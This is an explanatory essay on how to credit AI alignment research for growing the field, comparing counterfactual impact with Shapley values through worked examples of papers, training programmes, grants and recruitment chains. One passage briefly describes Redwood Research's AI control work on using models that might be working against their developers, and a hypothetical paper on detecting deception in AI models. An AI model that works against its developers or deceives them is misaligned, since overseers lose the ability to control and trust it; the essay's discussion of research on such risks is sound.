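# Crediting alignment research for its effects on the growth of the field

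## How a research result can matter by growing the field

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. People who fund or conduct it want to know how much good a given result has done or might do. Some of that good is the direct effect of the result's content. For example, a new training method might make a model less likely to deceive its users, or a finding might lead developers to avoid an unsafe design. A result can also have a field-building effect by bringing people, money or credibility to the field, and the newcomers may go on to solve problems that the original researchers never worked on.

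An impact estimate is an attempt to quantify such effects. *Global Landscape of Research Impact Assessment* (Graham and Hanney, 2026), a briefing for a funders' forum hosted by Wellcome and the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, describes estimates for both finished work and proposals. It gives four reasons why a funder might want one: accountability to whoever supplied the money, allocation of future funds, analysis of what works, and advocacy, meaning campaigning to keep or increase a budget. The purpose matters because someone defending a budget has an incentive to estimate high. Critics have sometimes made this objection to studies of the economic return on research.

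Evaluators of medical research have counted field-building effects for years. *Research impact* (Greenhalgh, Raftery and colleagues, 2016) reviews a survey of 242 researchers funded by Australia's National Breast Cancer Foundation. The survey counted research training, research capacity and further funding as impacts, alongside changes in policy (10%) and in clinical practice (14%). The choice of which effects to include can greatly change an estimate. In a British study of cardiovascular research, also in the review, health gains alone gave a return of 9% a year, and wider economic spill-overs added 30%. The 9% itself assumed that UK research deserved 17% of the credit for the health gains. *Research impact* warns that short-term, proximate effects are easier to attribute, while infrastructure, political support and partnerships build up slowly and are sometimes not measured at all. Including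 field building therefore makes an estimate less certain, but an estimate without it is likely to miss a real effect.

### The product model and the field building model

In *AI Governance* (2020), the political scientist Allan Dafoe makes the best-known case for counting these effects in AI. AI governance is the study of how societies make decisions about AI, and of the institutions that would help them decide well. Dafoe describes research as a two-stage process. Researchers produce assets, and other people (AI researchers, chief executives, generals, diplomats) later draw on those assets to make important decisions. The assets include written answers to questions, a shared perception of the risks, competent advisers, and the credibility and connections that get those advisers a hearing.

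On what Dafoe calls the product model, the value of research lies mainly in the written answers. The model suits applied work on a well-defined problem, and his example is research towards a COVID-19 vaccine. He thinks it badly undervalues work on AI. His own guess is that "perhaps ~80%" of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product, and he names five:

- bringing diverse expertise to bear on the subject
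- making the researchers themselves more competent
- giving authority and prestige to people with thoughtful views on long-term risk
- growing the network of researchers and its capacity to absorb junior talent
- screening, training, credentialing and placing junior researchers

He calls this the field building model. The list includes more than recruitment, so the 80% covers more than the value that comes from new recruits.

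Dafoe defends the figure by arguing that governance problems are hard to solve in advance. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard anticipate an arms race. But no one could have written a usable plan for controlling nuclear weapons decades ahead, because the attempt to agree on international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe, technical details and the quirks of particular officials. It helped that people like Robert Oppenheimer were on hand, with the knowledge to draft a serious proposal once the situation was clear. Dafoe expects that plans for AI written many years ahead will almost certainly fail too, but that the people who tried to write them will be better prepared.

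This argument is about governance and applies only partly to technical alignment. Engineers can use a training method without its inventor's help, which is much less true of a negotiating strategy. Dafoe estimated in a footnote that the product accounts for more of the value in AI safety than in governance, though still less than half. Both estimates are one expert's judgment from 2020 and were not derived from data. He also expected the product's share to grow as problems became clearer and required written solutions, so an estimate that was right in 2020 may not be right for work done in 2026.

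Dafoe writes that the best way to get the other assets may still be to produce good research products. He compares this with government support for basic science, where officials award grants mainly on the merits of the research, while the policy case for funding it rests on by-products such as expertise, talent networks and spin-off firms. If he is right, the field-building effect depends on the quality of the research, and funders cannot simply pay for the effect instead. A ratio for the field as a whole also does not apply to each paper in it. Taken as a fixed ratio, 80% would make every paper worth five times its content, which is wrong for a weak paper that trains and convinces nobody.

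### Shah's list

Technical researchers had a similar disagreement the same year. In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, a talk to Stanford students, Buck Shlegeris (2020) laid out the chain of beliefs behind his job at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit. He put 95% on the claim that cheap artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every area, would transform the world. He put 60% on AGI plausibly coming soon, 70% on thinking ahead being useful, 70% on developers adopting good solutions, and 50% on his own research being the right kind. The product of these probabilities is about 14%.

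Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who by 2025 headed AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied in the comments that the last three beliefs were not essential for him, because he also cared about other sources of impact. The first was field building, because research done now trains people who can find solutions later, when there is more evidence about what powerful systems look like. The second was credibility, because a solution is useless if the builders of AI systems ignore it, and research helps establish safety researchers as the people to consult. The third was influence on strategy, because people are less likely to build systems that research has shown to be risky, even if the research offers no solution. This third source is close to a direct effect, because the content of the finding changes people's plans.

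The list changes the estimate a lot. Without the last three beliefs, Shlegeris's own figures give 57%. A full estimate would also have to multiply this by the chance that the indirect routes work, and Shah gave no number for that.

Shlegeris had mentioned field building in the talk, among what he called "lame meta reasons". The reasoning is that if research done in the last five years before AGI is ten times as useful as research done today, it makes sense to build the field early so that many capable people are working in it by then. Those people need something to do in the meantime. In reply to Shah, he agreed that the items on the list were plausible and important, and observed that researchers who hope to have their impact by establishing a strong community tend, partly for that reason, to do different research from his. The choice between the two goals therefore affects which papers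 get written, as well as how people judge them afterwards. Shah later disagreed with the grantmaker Oliver Habryka about how much of DeepMind's alignment work was meant to make the subject look legitimate.

### Four channels

Research results most visibly grow the field through recruitment, when someone reads a result and decides to work on the problem. The usual example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations take place inside a trained AI model. The host of a podcast from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, introducing Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team on the subject, estimated that it had grown from "probably a handful" of people to potentially hundreds in five years. This rough estimate doesn't distinguish newcomers who came because of a particular paper from those who came because of a tutorial, a mentor or an advertised job.

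Recruitment can also go wrong. A student in Shlegeris's audience suggested that a movement launched too early might fizzle out and be harder to restart when it mattered. Shlegeris replied that some people believe MIRI's years of eccentric argument on the internet put serious machine learning researchers off the subject, and he called the worry real. A field-building effect can therefore be negative, and this can't be measured by counting recruits, because that count leaves out the people who were put off.

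Doing research trains the people who do it, and would do so even if nobody read the paper. Dafoe says that research and conversation taught him a great deal about international control of AI, most of which he can't easily write down but can still draw on when a concrete situation comes up. Supervisors can also train other people. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he can have far more impact by making 10 to 20 other researchers better. However, outsiders can't easily see how much a supervisor's students gain, and any competent supervisor would have produced some of that gain.

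A research result may also bring money into the field. Greenhalgh and colleagues report that an assessment of the charity Asthma UK found considerable follow-on funding from the research it had supported, while only a small number of projects achieved wider impacts such as better health. A striking alignment result might attract funders in the same way. The field's total funding grows if a donor would otherwise have spent the money on personal luxuries, but a foundation that moves a grant from one alignment team to another adds nothing unless the second team is better.

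The last channel is authority with the companies that build AI systems. Shah mentioned it briefly in 2020, and in a December 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin he gave an example from inside Google DeepMind. He said the outside research most useful to the company was the nonprofit Redwood Research's work on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it might be working against its developers. Google DeepMind already planned to monitor its models, he said, but Redwood contributed a framework for judging how well the monitoring works, and in particular a distinction between trusted and untrusted models.

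Much of that is a direct effect, since the company wanted the ideas. Authority matters one step earlier, when busy people decide whose papers to read, and it can then raise the value of other results from the same field. But Shah advises outsiders to treat AI companies as apathetic, because a safety change to a model can upset a hundred other requirements and a company can take on only a few such changes at a time. He said the bottleneck on his own team had become implementation rather than ideas. A field with high standing would therefore gain little from its authority if it had no proposals that a company could readily adopt.

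Standing can also matter by changing what researchers expect. Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* includes a "cultural shift" in which machine learning researchers come to expect a better understanding of how models work. In the list's analogy, people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what to worry about in a bigger one, but once they have seen a proper structural analysis, they notice when it is missing. Developers could change their habits in this way without anyone joining the field.

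### A student, a programme and a foundation

Suppose a student reads a paper on detecting deception in AI models and decides to work on alignment. A training programme admits her, a foundation pays for her place, and she goes on to do ten years of useful research. Without the paper, she would have gone into banking. She also needed both the programme and the funding to enter the field.

A contributor's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that contributor. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* explains that estimating what would have happened means removing only that contributor and letting everyone else act as they would have in that case. In the story as told, the field loses ten years of research if the foundation is removed. But if another donor would have stepped in a year later, and her career would merely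 have started late, the foundation's counterfactual impact would be about one year of research.

In the version where the paper, the programme and the foundation were all necessary, the ten years of research would not have happened if any one of them had been missing. Each can therefore be correctly credited with all ten years, but adding the three credits together gives thirty, which is double counting. Shares that sum to ten require a different rule. The best-known candidate is the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined.

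Even ten years may be too high. Suppose the programme has a fixed number of places, and the applicant who just missed out would have done seven years of research if admitted, but left for another career. Then the paper that brought the student in added only three years of research to the field. The other seven are displacement, a gain offset by the loss of other useful work. Displacement can also happen outside alignment. If the student had been heading for malaria research instead of banking, the field would have gained just as much, but the world would have gained less because malaria research would have lost a researcher.

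It also matters how legible a piece of work is, meaning how easily outsiders such as funders, recruits or officials can see and understand its worth. The foundation can count the student when she enrols, when she finishes and when a laboratory hires her. An expert might need months to find out whether the paper's method would catch deception in a much stronger model, and the rejected applicant appears in no one's records. But legibility does not always favour field building. Dafoe notes that researchers applying for grants have an incentive to tell a "compelling, concrete, narrative" about their intended research, which pushes them towards the product, while the skill an author gains from doing the work is about as hard to see as anything in the story.

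### Choosing the next grant and assigning credit

A year later the foundation has to decide whether to pay for another place, and it has to say in its annual report how much of the student's work it made possible. Statisticians call the first a question about the effects of causes and the second a question about the causes of effects. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, start from a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that the drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. A woman deciding whether to take the drug needs to forecast her chance of diabetes if she takes it and her chance if she does not. Once she has taken it and developed diabetes, the remaining uncertainty is whether the drug caused it. Dawid and Musio argue that the decision does not require counterfactuals, but that the attribution does, and that the attribution is partly arbitrary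 in a way that further information can reduce but in general not remove.

The same gap exists with students. Suppose 30 out of 100 students who receive the paper enter the field, against 12 out of 100 similar students who do not receive it. Someone deciding whether to send the paper to another hundred can expect about 18 more entrants, and needs to know little else. It is harder to tell whether the paper caused a particular one of the 30 to enter. If the 30 include all 12 who would have entered anyway, the paper made the difference for 18 of them, or 60%. If the paper put off all 12 and attracted 30 others, it made the difference for all 30. The second case is far-fetched, but the figures are consistent with both. Dawid and Musio express this kind of ambiguity as a range for the "probability of causation", here 60% to 100%, which facts about the individuals may narrow.

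Even the easier question needs a fair comparison. Comparing students who chose to read an alignment paper with students who didn't would exaggerate the paper's effect, because the readers were probably leaning towards the field already. Dawid and Musio describe the same problem in medicine, where wanting a treatment may indicate how healthy the patient is.

Credit affects whom people thank, promote and pay, and researchers who expect to receive it may change what they work on. But it is a poor guide to what to fund next. The paper in the example is already written, and withholding credit will not recover what was spent on it. If the programme turned away forty qualified applicants last year for lack of money, another paper that interests students will mostly add to the number turned away, whereas paying for another place would admit one more student. If the programme has empty places, the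 foundation would do better to fund another paper.

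## Dividing credit when several contributors were needed

In its annual report, the foundation in the example could claim all ten years of the student's research or only a share. Each choice follows from a different formula, and the two formulas can give different results for which contributors mattered as well as for how much they mattered.

### The two formulas

Both begin with a function, v, which gives the value that any group of contributors would produce without the others. Game theorists call such a group a coalition. If N is the set of all n contributors, v(N) is what they achieved together. The counterfactual impact of a contributor i is

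impact(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, compares many more situations, because it averages what i adds over every possible order of arrival. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, a set of slides for a course in game theory, give a formula equivalent to

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every coalition S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of contributors in S. The last bracket is the amount i adds to S. The fraction before it is the proportion of arrival orders in which the members of S, and nobody else, come before i.

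There are many ways to divide a total, and the case for this one rests on a theorem. Jackson and colleagues state that only the Shapley value has all of these properties:

- The shares add up to the total (efficiency).
- Two contributors who would add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares (symmetry).
- A contributor who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing (the dummy player property).
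- If the same contributors have two separate achievements, each one's share of the combined total is the sum of the two separate shares (additivity).

Additivity is the least intuitive of the four, and Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, showed that it need not be assumed. He kept efficiency and symmetry and replaced the other two with the condition that a contributor's share must not fall if they come to add more to some coalitions and no less to any other. The Shapley value is again the only division that meets all the conditions. The new condition is easy to accept, since a training programme that became more useful in all circumstances should not lose credit for it.

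Anyone who thinks these properties are fair must therefore accept the Shapley value as a way of dividing credit. But the properties concern only how credit is divided, not what a contributor should do next.

### One recruit, three cases

If a paper, a programme and a grant were all necessary to bring one recruit into the field, there would have been no recruit without any one of them. Each therefore has a counterfactual impact of one recruit, and the three claims add up to 300% of the actual effect. The Shapley value instead averages what each contributor adds across the six possible orders of arrival. Only the last to arrive adds anything, and each comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets one third of the credit.

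Leaving aside the programme and the grant, suppose the student read two papers, either of which would have persuaded her to join the field. Each paper's counterfactual impact is zero, because the other would still have persuaded her, even though she would not have joined without at least one of them. The Shapley calculation credits the recruit to whichever paper comes first. Each paper comes first in half of the possible orders, so each gets half the credit.

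*Shapley values* (Nuño Sempere, 2019) gives the invention of calculus as an example. Newton and Leibniz each have a counterfactual impact of zero because the other would have invented it anyway, but each has a Shapley value of one half. Sempere also applies this to harm, imagining ten people who each copy and release a dangerous AI model, where the first release does all the damage. Each person has a counterfactual impact of zero but a Shapley value of minus one tenth of the damage.

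In the third case the grant is necessary, but it would have been enough for the student either to read the paper or to hear a talk. She did both. The six orders of arrival are:

| Order of arrival | Contributor whose arrival secures the recruit |
|---|---|
| paper, talk, grant | grant |
| talk, paper, grant | grant |
| paper, grant, talk | grant |
| talk, grant, paper | grant |
| grant, paper, talk | paper |
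| grant, talk, paper | talk |

The grant has a Shapley value of two thirds, and the paper and the talk have one sixth each. Under counterfactual credit, the grant gets 1 and the other two get 0. These counterfactual shares add up to 100%, even though the paper and the talk get nothing and at least one of them was needed. A total of 100% therefore doesn't show that everyone who helped has received some credit.

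Papers of this kind can be useful despite the zero. This one made no difference because there was also a talk. If the speaker does not return next year, a similar paper could be decisive for the next student.

### The argument about triple counting

People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, have argued about such cases since at least 2018. *Counterfactual reasoning*, a topic page on the movement's online forum, lists the main posts. One of the earliest, *Triple counting impact in EA*, opens with a story about the World Health Organization in the 1990s, when separate groups estimated deaths from different diseases. A staff member added up the figures for malaria, diarrhoea, tuberculosis and measles in one poorer country and got more than the total number of deaths there.

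The post's author feared that charities were making the same mistake. A donor might hear about effective giving from one organisation, sign pledges run by two others, and give $1,000 through a fourth. If each of the four spent $500 on reaching donors like this one, each can report raising two dollars for every dollar spent, even though together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. The post makes the same point about new charities, where the founders, the organisation that advised them and the first donors can all say that nothing would have happened without them. The author proposed open and consistent methods and, above all, independent evaluation, while the Shapley value came up only in the comments.

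The student's case has the same structure. Suppose the paper, the programme and the grant cost $200,000 each. Each of the three organisations can report that it paid $20,000 per year of research, but together they paid $60,000 per year of research.

*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, written in reply, argues that the individual claims are sound. Each claim concerns a different hypothetical case, in which one contributor is absent and the others remain, so their sum does not measure anything. Finding what the three achieved together requires removing all three at once, which gives ten years.

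This reply is correct, and totals above 100% are normal when contributors depend on one another. The mistake is to add up the annual reports to measure what the whole field has achieved, or to treat $20,000 as the price of a research year without asking who else has to pay. If the paper is already out and the programme has already paid for an empty place, $20,000 is the right figure for the next donor. A donor who would have to pay for all three should use $60,000. If an alternative costs $40,000 a year, the better choice depends on which of the three costs are still unpaid.

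Counterfactual claims can also add up to less than the total impact. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* describes a charity that commits $1 million to mosquito nets. Without that commitment, a government aid department would have spent $500,000 on nets, but it spent the money on something else instead. Sempere works through the case in which this other spending is half as valuable. Measured in dollars' worth of nets, the two together have produced $1.25 million. The charity's counterfactual impact is $750,000, because without it the department would have bought $500,000 worth of nets. The department's is $250,000. These add up to $1 million, $250,000 less than the total. The Shapley values, $875,000 for the charity and $375,000 for the department, add up to the full amount.

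When two funders of alignment research want to support the same student, whichever one does may report almost no impact because the other would have funded her. But the other then has money for somebody else, and a report that leaves this out understates the first funder's impact.

Organisations may also discount their own claims. In the forum discussion, 80,000 Hours reported that it rarely claimed more than 30% of a career change. It usually assumed that the person would have made the same move anyway, between six months and four years later. It therefore thought the organisations were unlikely to be claiming much more than 100% between them. That is plausible for organisations that are equally careful, but it was one organisation's impression of its own sector. An audit of actual claims would settle whether overcounting or undercounting is the bigger problem, but the discussion did not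 produce one.

Another participant described asking campaign groups how much credit they deserved for a policy change. The groups gave answers like "40%", and it was unclear what these meant. It worked better to ask when the change would have happened without them, which is a hard question but a definite one. Surveys that ask recruits to divide 100% among the things that influenced them also produce percentages whose meaning is unclear.

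### Choosing projects by share of credit

Sempere argued that people should use the Shapley value to choose projects as well as to divide credit fairly. His first example comes from Rohin Shah, the alignment researcher who replied to Shlegeris in 2020. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can pay for a joint project that needs both gifts and produces 15 units of good, or each can pay for a separate project that produces 10. Each has a counterfactual impact of 15 if both choose the joint project and 10 if they fund separate ones. If they both go by the larger counterfactual impact, they will choose the joint project and produce 15 units in total instead of 20. Each person's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so if they go by Shapley values, they will choose the separate projects.

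The loss can be larger with more people. In another of Sempere's examples, twenty people can either join a project worth 100 that needs all of them, or each do something worth 10 alone. They all join the project and produce 100 if each maximises counterfactual impact, but work alone and produce 200 if each maximises Shapley value. Sempere also gave an informal proof that people who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will together maximise the total good done per dollar.

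Alignment organisations could end up in the position of Alice and Bob. A research group, a training programme and a foundation might all put their staff into one ambitious fellowship because each can claim credit for all the fellows, even though they might have achieved more by working separately.

Defenders of counterfactual reasoning reply that Alice's estimate is wrong because it ignores how her choice can change what Bob does. If Bob would switch to his separate project once Alice withdrew from the joint one, her withdrawal would raise the total from 15 to 20, so she should withdraw. If Bob will pay for the joint project whatever she does, she should join him, because 15 is better than the 10 she could produce alone. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) makes this argument using a rescue mission as an example, and concludes that none of the apparent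 counterexamples to the counterfactual view are real ones.

That conclusion is too strong. Suppose Alice and Bob each correctly expect the other to stay with the joint project. If only one of them left, that person would produce 10 and the project would fail, so neither can raise the total by leaving alone. Both reason correctly about the counterfactual, yet the total stays at 15. To reach 20, both must leave, which will happen only if they talk to each other or one has reason to think the other will follow.

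Going by one's share of the credit can also lead to a bad decision. The same blog post retells a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hundred people will die unless four rescuers all take part in a mission, but one of the four could instead go elsewhere and save fifty people alone. Each rescuer's equal share of the hundred is 25, so a rescuer who compares shares will leave, and fifty people will be saved instead of a hundred.

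Equal division is cruder than the Shapley value, which can account for what a contributor could do elsewhere. Suppose the fourth rescuer can always save 50 alone, and the full team can save 100. This rescuer adds 100 in the quarter of arrival orders where they arrive last and 50 in the rest, for an average of 62.5. That is more than the 50 from going elsewhere, so the rescuer should stay. The answer depends on how the evaluator sets up the problem, and someone who only compares the share from one project with the share from another, as in the example of Alice and Bob, would get this case wrong.

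How to divide credit also depends on whether the other contributors have already decided. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* describes a project worth $1 billion that needs one last contribution of $2. A contributor who takes one billionth of the credit will count the benefit as $1 and keep the $2, and the $1 billion will be lost. This looks absurd only because everyone else has already paid. If a billion people still had to decide whether to pay $2 each, they would be right to refuse, because the project would cost $2 billion and bring in $1 billion. In a comment on Sempere's post, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested applying the Shapley value only to people whose decisions are still "live" and treating everyone else's decisions as fixed. When only one decision is live, the Shapley value equals the counterfactual impact.

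The Shapley value can mislead even when all the decisions are still open. Manheim (2023), in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, considered three teams that each have a 50% chance of developing a vaccine. If the other two will try anyway, a team makes the difference only if it succeeds and both of them fail, which has a 12.5% chance of happening. The three figures add up to 37.5%, while the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. Manheim worried that if each team relied on the 12.5% figure, all three might decide against developing a vaccine that was well worth the effort.

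A commenter added costs to the example. Let success be worth 8 and let each attempt cost 2. The expected results, after costs, are:

| Teams that try | Expected value | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

It is best for one or two teams to try. But a team that expects both of the others to try will see an expected gain of 1 for a cost of 2 and stay out. If all three think this way, nobody tries. The Shapley value leads to the opposite mistake, in which all three try because each has a positive net share of one third. The net result is then 1 when it could have been 2.

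Another commenter objected that a positive share only makes an attempt better than nothing, and that a team should compare it with the other things it could do. But even if the cost of 2 is the value of the other work a team gives up, all three teams still try, because each team's share of the expected 7 is about 2.3. The example therefore contradicts Sempere's claim that people who follow their Shapley values will together do the most good. The same reasoning applies to three research groups that each plan a demonstration, hoping to win over the same large funder.

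The practical solution in the comments was for the teams to agree on who should try. Manheim eventually accepted that Shapley values were the wrong tool for choosing what to fund and edited the post. But he did not find "just model counterfactuals better" useful advice, because it leaves open how to cooperate with people who are also modelling you. His example was GiveWell, a charity evaluator, which had estimated how much other large funders would cut their malaria spending in response to its own. Those funders decide again every year, so they can learn to wait for GiveWell's money.

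A foundation choosing its next grant can use ideas from both sides. It needs to forecast what other funders, programmes and researchers will do with and without the grant, over more than one year if they are likely to adapt. If the forecast is poor because the others are waiting to see what the foundation does, the foundation should talk to them. Assigning each contributor a percentage of the credit would not help with the forecast or the talks.

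Assigning credit in the annual report is a different question from deciding what to do. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* criticized the philosopher Leif Wenar, who had asked whether a donor who pays for a mosquito net deserves all the credit for saving a child, given that the child's mother chose to use it. One reader commented that Wenar was discussing how to assign credit and Parfit how to decide. On that reading, both can be right. The donor should give, because a child will die otherwise, but should not speak as if the mother had done nothing.

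### What an evaluator would have to know

The Shapley value is difficult to use even for assigning credit. With three contributors there are eight possible coalitions, counting the empty one, and the evaluator has seen the result of only the full set. Calculating all three counterfactual impacts requires estimating the results for the three pairs. Calculating the Shapley values also requires estimating the result for each contributor alone. With ten contributors, the counterfactual impacts require ten estimates and the Shapley values require 1,022.

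Computing power is a minor part of the problem, because a computer can average over a sample of arrival orders. But someone still has to judge the value of every coalition in the sample. Côté and Steuwer (2022) argue in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* that nobody can do this in many important cases.

The philosophers Côté and Steuwer mainly criticize what they call "myopic marginalism", the assumption that the next dollar will do about as much good as the last. This assumption works for mosquito nets but can fail badly when benefits come in lumps. They imagine a farmer who needs to move a rock that takes two people to lift. The first worker achieves nothing, and the second appears to achieve everything. A farmer who had seen only the first worker's result would never hire a second. The Shapley value correctly gives each worker half the credit, and Côté and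 Steuwer accept that in principle it would give accurate estimates for lumpy benefits in general.

But the farmer knows two people are enough. Côté and Steuwer compare this with campaigns against harmful customs such as footbinding in China. Footbinding had lasted a thousand years, but it ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. A family that abandoned the custom alone damaged its daughters' marriage prospects, so early converts were worse off until their numbers reached a tipping point. Nobody knew beforehand where that point was. Footbinding existed only in China, so there was no earlier case to learn from, and evidence about customs elsewhere may not apply. An evaluator who knows only that the threshold lies somewhere between one person and the whole population cannot say what a coalition of a given size would have achieved.

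They allow some exceptions. The builders of a water treatment plant know roughly how much they must spend before it can treat any water, and after that the benefits rise smoothly. A training programme is a little like this, because it needs premises, staff and some mentors before it can take anyone, and its managers know what these cost. It is much harder to estimate how many researchers a new subject needs before universities will hire in it, or how many striking results it takes before a government sets up an institute.

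This ignorance matters even in the small case of the grant, the paper and the talk. Suppose the foundation is sure that the grant was necessary but does not know what the talk contributed. If the talk would have been enough without the paper, the Shapley values are two thirds for the grant and one sixth each for the paper and the talk. If the talk had no effect, the grant and the paper get one half each. If the student needed both, all three get one third. The paper's share therefore ranges from one sixth to one half, and the grant's from one third to two thirds, depending on facts about the student's mind that she may not know herself. The grant's counterfactual impact is 1 in all three cases.

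An evaluator could put a probability on each version and report the average share. Game theorists have also proposed rules for dividing a total when the values of only some coalitions are known. Both approaches are reasonable, but neither supplies the missing facts. Writing about how to choose charities, Côté and Steuwer conclude that evaluators should admit that their methods distinguish between charities less finely than they would like. A foundation could follow that advice by reporting "about half, and possibly a third or two thirds".

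### Who counts as a contributor

All these calculations assume a fixed list of contributors. Sempere tested what happens when the list changes, using invented figures for an Indian state of 10 million people. The government spends $60 million and would vaccinate 30% of the population by itself. A charity spends $100,000 on reminders, which are useless without the government's clinics, and the rate rises to 35%, or 500,000 more people. With two contributors, the charity's Shapley value is half of that increase, or 250,000 vaccinations, at a cost of 40 cents each.

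Then he replaced the government with ten agencies, all of them necessary. The charity is now one of eleven contributors to the extra vaccinations, and its Shapley value falls to about 45,000, or $2.20 per vaccination. The clinics, the reminders and the number of people vaccinated haven't changed. In this example the charity still looks much more cost-effective than any of the agencies, which cost about $17 per vaccination, so the ranking is unchanged. But the charity's own figure has changed by a factor of more than five because the government was counted as ten contributors instead of one.

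The recruit's case is just as sensitive to how contributors are counted. When the paper, the programme and the grant were all necessary, each got a third of the credit. If the paper had three authors, none of whom could have written it without the others, there are five necessary contributors, and each gets a fifth. The authors together then get three fifths, and the foundation's share falls from a third to a fifth.

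Merging can also increase contributors' share of the credit. When either the paper or the talk would have been enough, each got one sixth. If one laboratory produced both and counts as a single contributor, it and the foundation are both necessary, so each gets one half. The laboratory gains, since the paper and the talk had only one third between them. Under the Shapley value, contributors get more credit by merging if they could replace one another, but less if they need one another.

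An organisation that wanted more credit could exploit this. *Merging and Splitting in Cooperative Games* (2012) treats it as a general weakness of rules for dividing gains, which groups can manipulate by merging into one player or splitting into several. Under a different rule, the Banzhaf value, two contributors neither gain nor lose by merging. This rule averages what a contributor adds to each coalition of the others, weighting all coalitions equally. But its shares need not add up to the total. They come to 75% when the paper, the programme and the grant are all necessary, and to 125% when the grant needs either the paper or the talk. Only the Shapley value has all four properties listed earlier, so no rule can have all four and also be immune to regrouping.

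The grant's counterfactual impact is the same whether the paper's authors count as three people or the laboratory counts as one. The laboratory's own figure does depend on grouping, because the paper and the talk each have a counterfactual impact of 0, while the laboratory that produced both has an impact of 1. This is less troubling, since removing one paper and removing a whole laboratory are different events.

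Credit shares depend on how far back contributions are traced, as well as on how the contributors are grouped. The student also needed her parents, her teachers and the people who built the computers she uses. If she later brings in recruits of her own, everybody who helped her has helped them too. With a hundred necessary contributors, each would get one hundredth of the credit, and the cost of a research year per unit of credit would be a hundred times the counterfactual cost. Sempere recognised that this makes it difficult to compare fields. If everybody reports counterfactual figures, a field that needs a hundred organisations to achieve anything will look cheap beside one that needs four. If a single organisation then switches to Shapley values, it will look worse than its neighbours only because it switched.

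Shapley values can give credit to potential contributors who did nothing. Sempere considers an organisation with one vacancy and several equally qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. With three applicants, the organisation's Shapley value is 75% of the value of the job, and each applicant's is about 8%, including the two who did not get the job. Their 8% makes some sense as a measure of bargaining power, since the organisation could have hired either of them. But it would be strange in an annual report, where readers expect credit to be for work that somebody did.

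Finally, the evaluator has to decide which things on the list count as agents. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* compares paying $100 to a person who delivers a life-saving medicine with paying $100 to a robot that does the same. If only people can share credit, the donor's impact doubles when the robot makes the delivery, though the patient gets the same medicine at the same price. Similarly, a training programme that replaced its human mentors with an AI tutor could raise its share of the credit for every recruit without teaching anyone more.

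## Counting effects that compound over time

So far the student has counted as one recruit. If she later persuades a classmate to join the field, and he persuades a colleague, the paper that first interested her has helped bring in three people, though only she could have been counted when she enrolled. This feedback loop, in which growth causes more growth, makes credit harder to assign because each new recruit adds to the credit that everyone earlier in the chain could claim.

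### Credit for a recruit's recruits

Suppose A recruits B, B recruits C and C recruits D. Each does one unit of useful work, and B, C and D would never have joined without the person who recruited them. Without A the field would lose all four people, so A's counterfactual impact is 4. By the same reasoning, B's is 3, C's is 2 and D's is 1. These add up to 10, although the four people do only four units of work.

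The Shapley value divides the credit for each person's work equally among everyone who was needed for it. D's work needed all four people, so each gets a quarter of the credit. C's work needed three people, B's needed two, and A's needed only A.

| Person | Counterfactual impact | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.08 |
| B | 3 | 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 1.08 |
| C | 2 | 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 0.58 |
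| D | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Total | 10 | 4 |

When a paper, a programme and a grant are all necessary for one recruit, their combined claims stay at three times the real effect. In a chain where each person recruits the next, the excess grows with every link, and ten people would together claim credit for the work of 55. The claim of A, the first person in the chain, also keeps rising after A has stopped recruiting, so a foundation that once paid for A could report a larger impact every year without doing anything new. The counterfactual method and the Shapley value both favour people who came early. D, the fourth person, does as much work as A but gets a quarter of A's credit under the counterfactual method and an eighth under the Shapley value.

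Real researchers recruit different numbers of people. Let r be the average number that each one brings in over a career, and suppose r is below 1. One founder then leads to r recruits, who lead to r² more, and so on. Counting the founder, the expected total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

The founder's own work is claimed once, by the founder. Two people claim the work of each direct recruit, three claim the work of each recruit's recruit, and the claims add up to

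1 + 2r + 3r² + 4r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)²

If ten researchers typically bring in eight others, r is 0.8. One founder then leads to 5 people, and the claims come to 25.

| r | People in the field | Sum of counterfactual claims | Founder's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 25 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 2.6 |

The founder's counterfactual impact equals the number of people in the field, so it doubles when r rises from 0.8 to 0.9. To tell these values apart, an evaluator would have to know whether ten researchers recruit eight people or nine, and few records could show that. The founder's Shapley value rises by only about a quarter, but it depends on the same uncertain number. If r is 1 or more, the series has no finite sum, and something outside the formula has to stop the growth.

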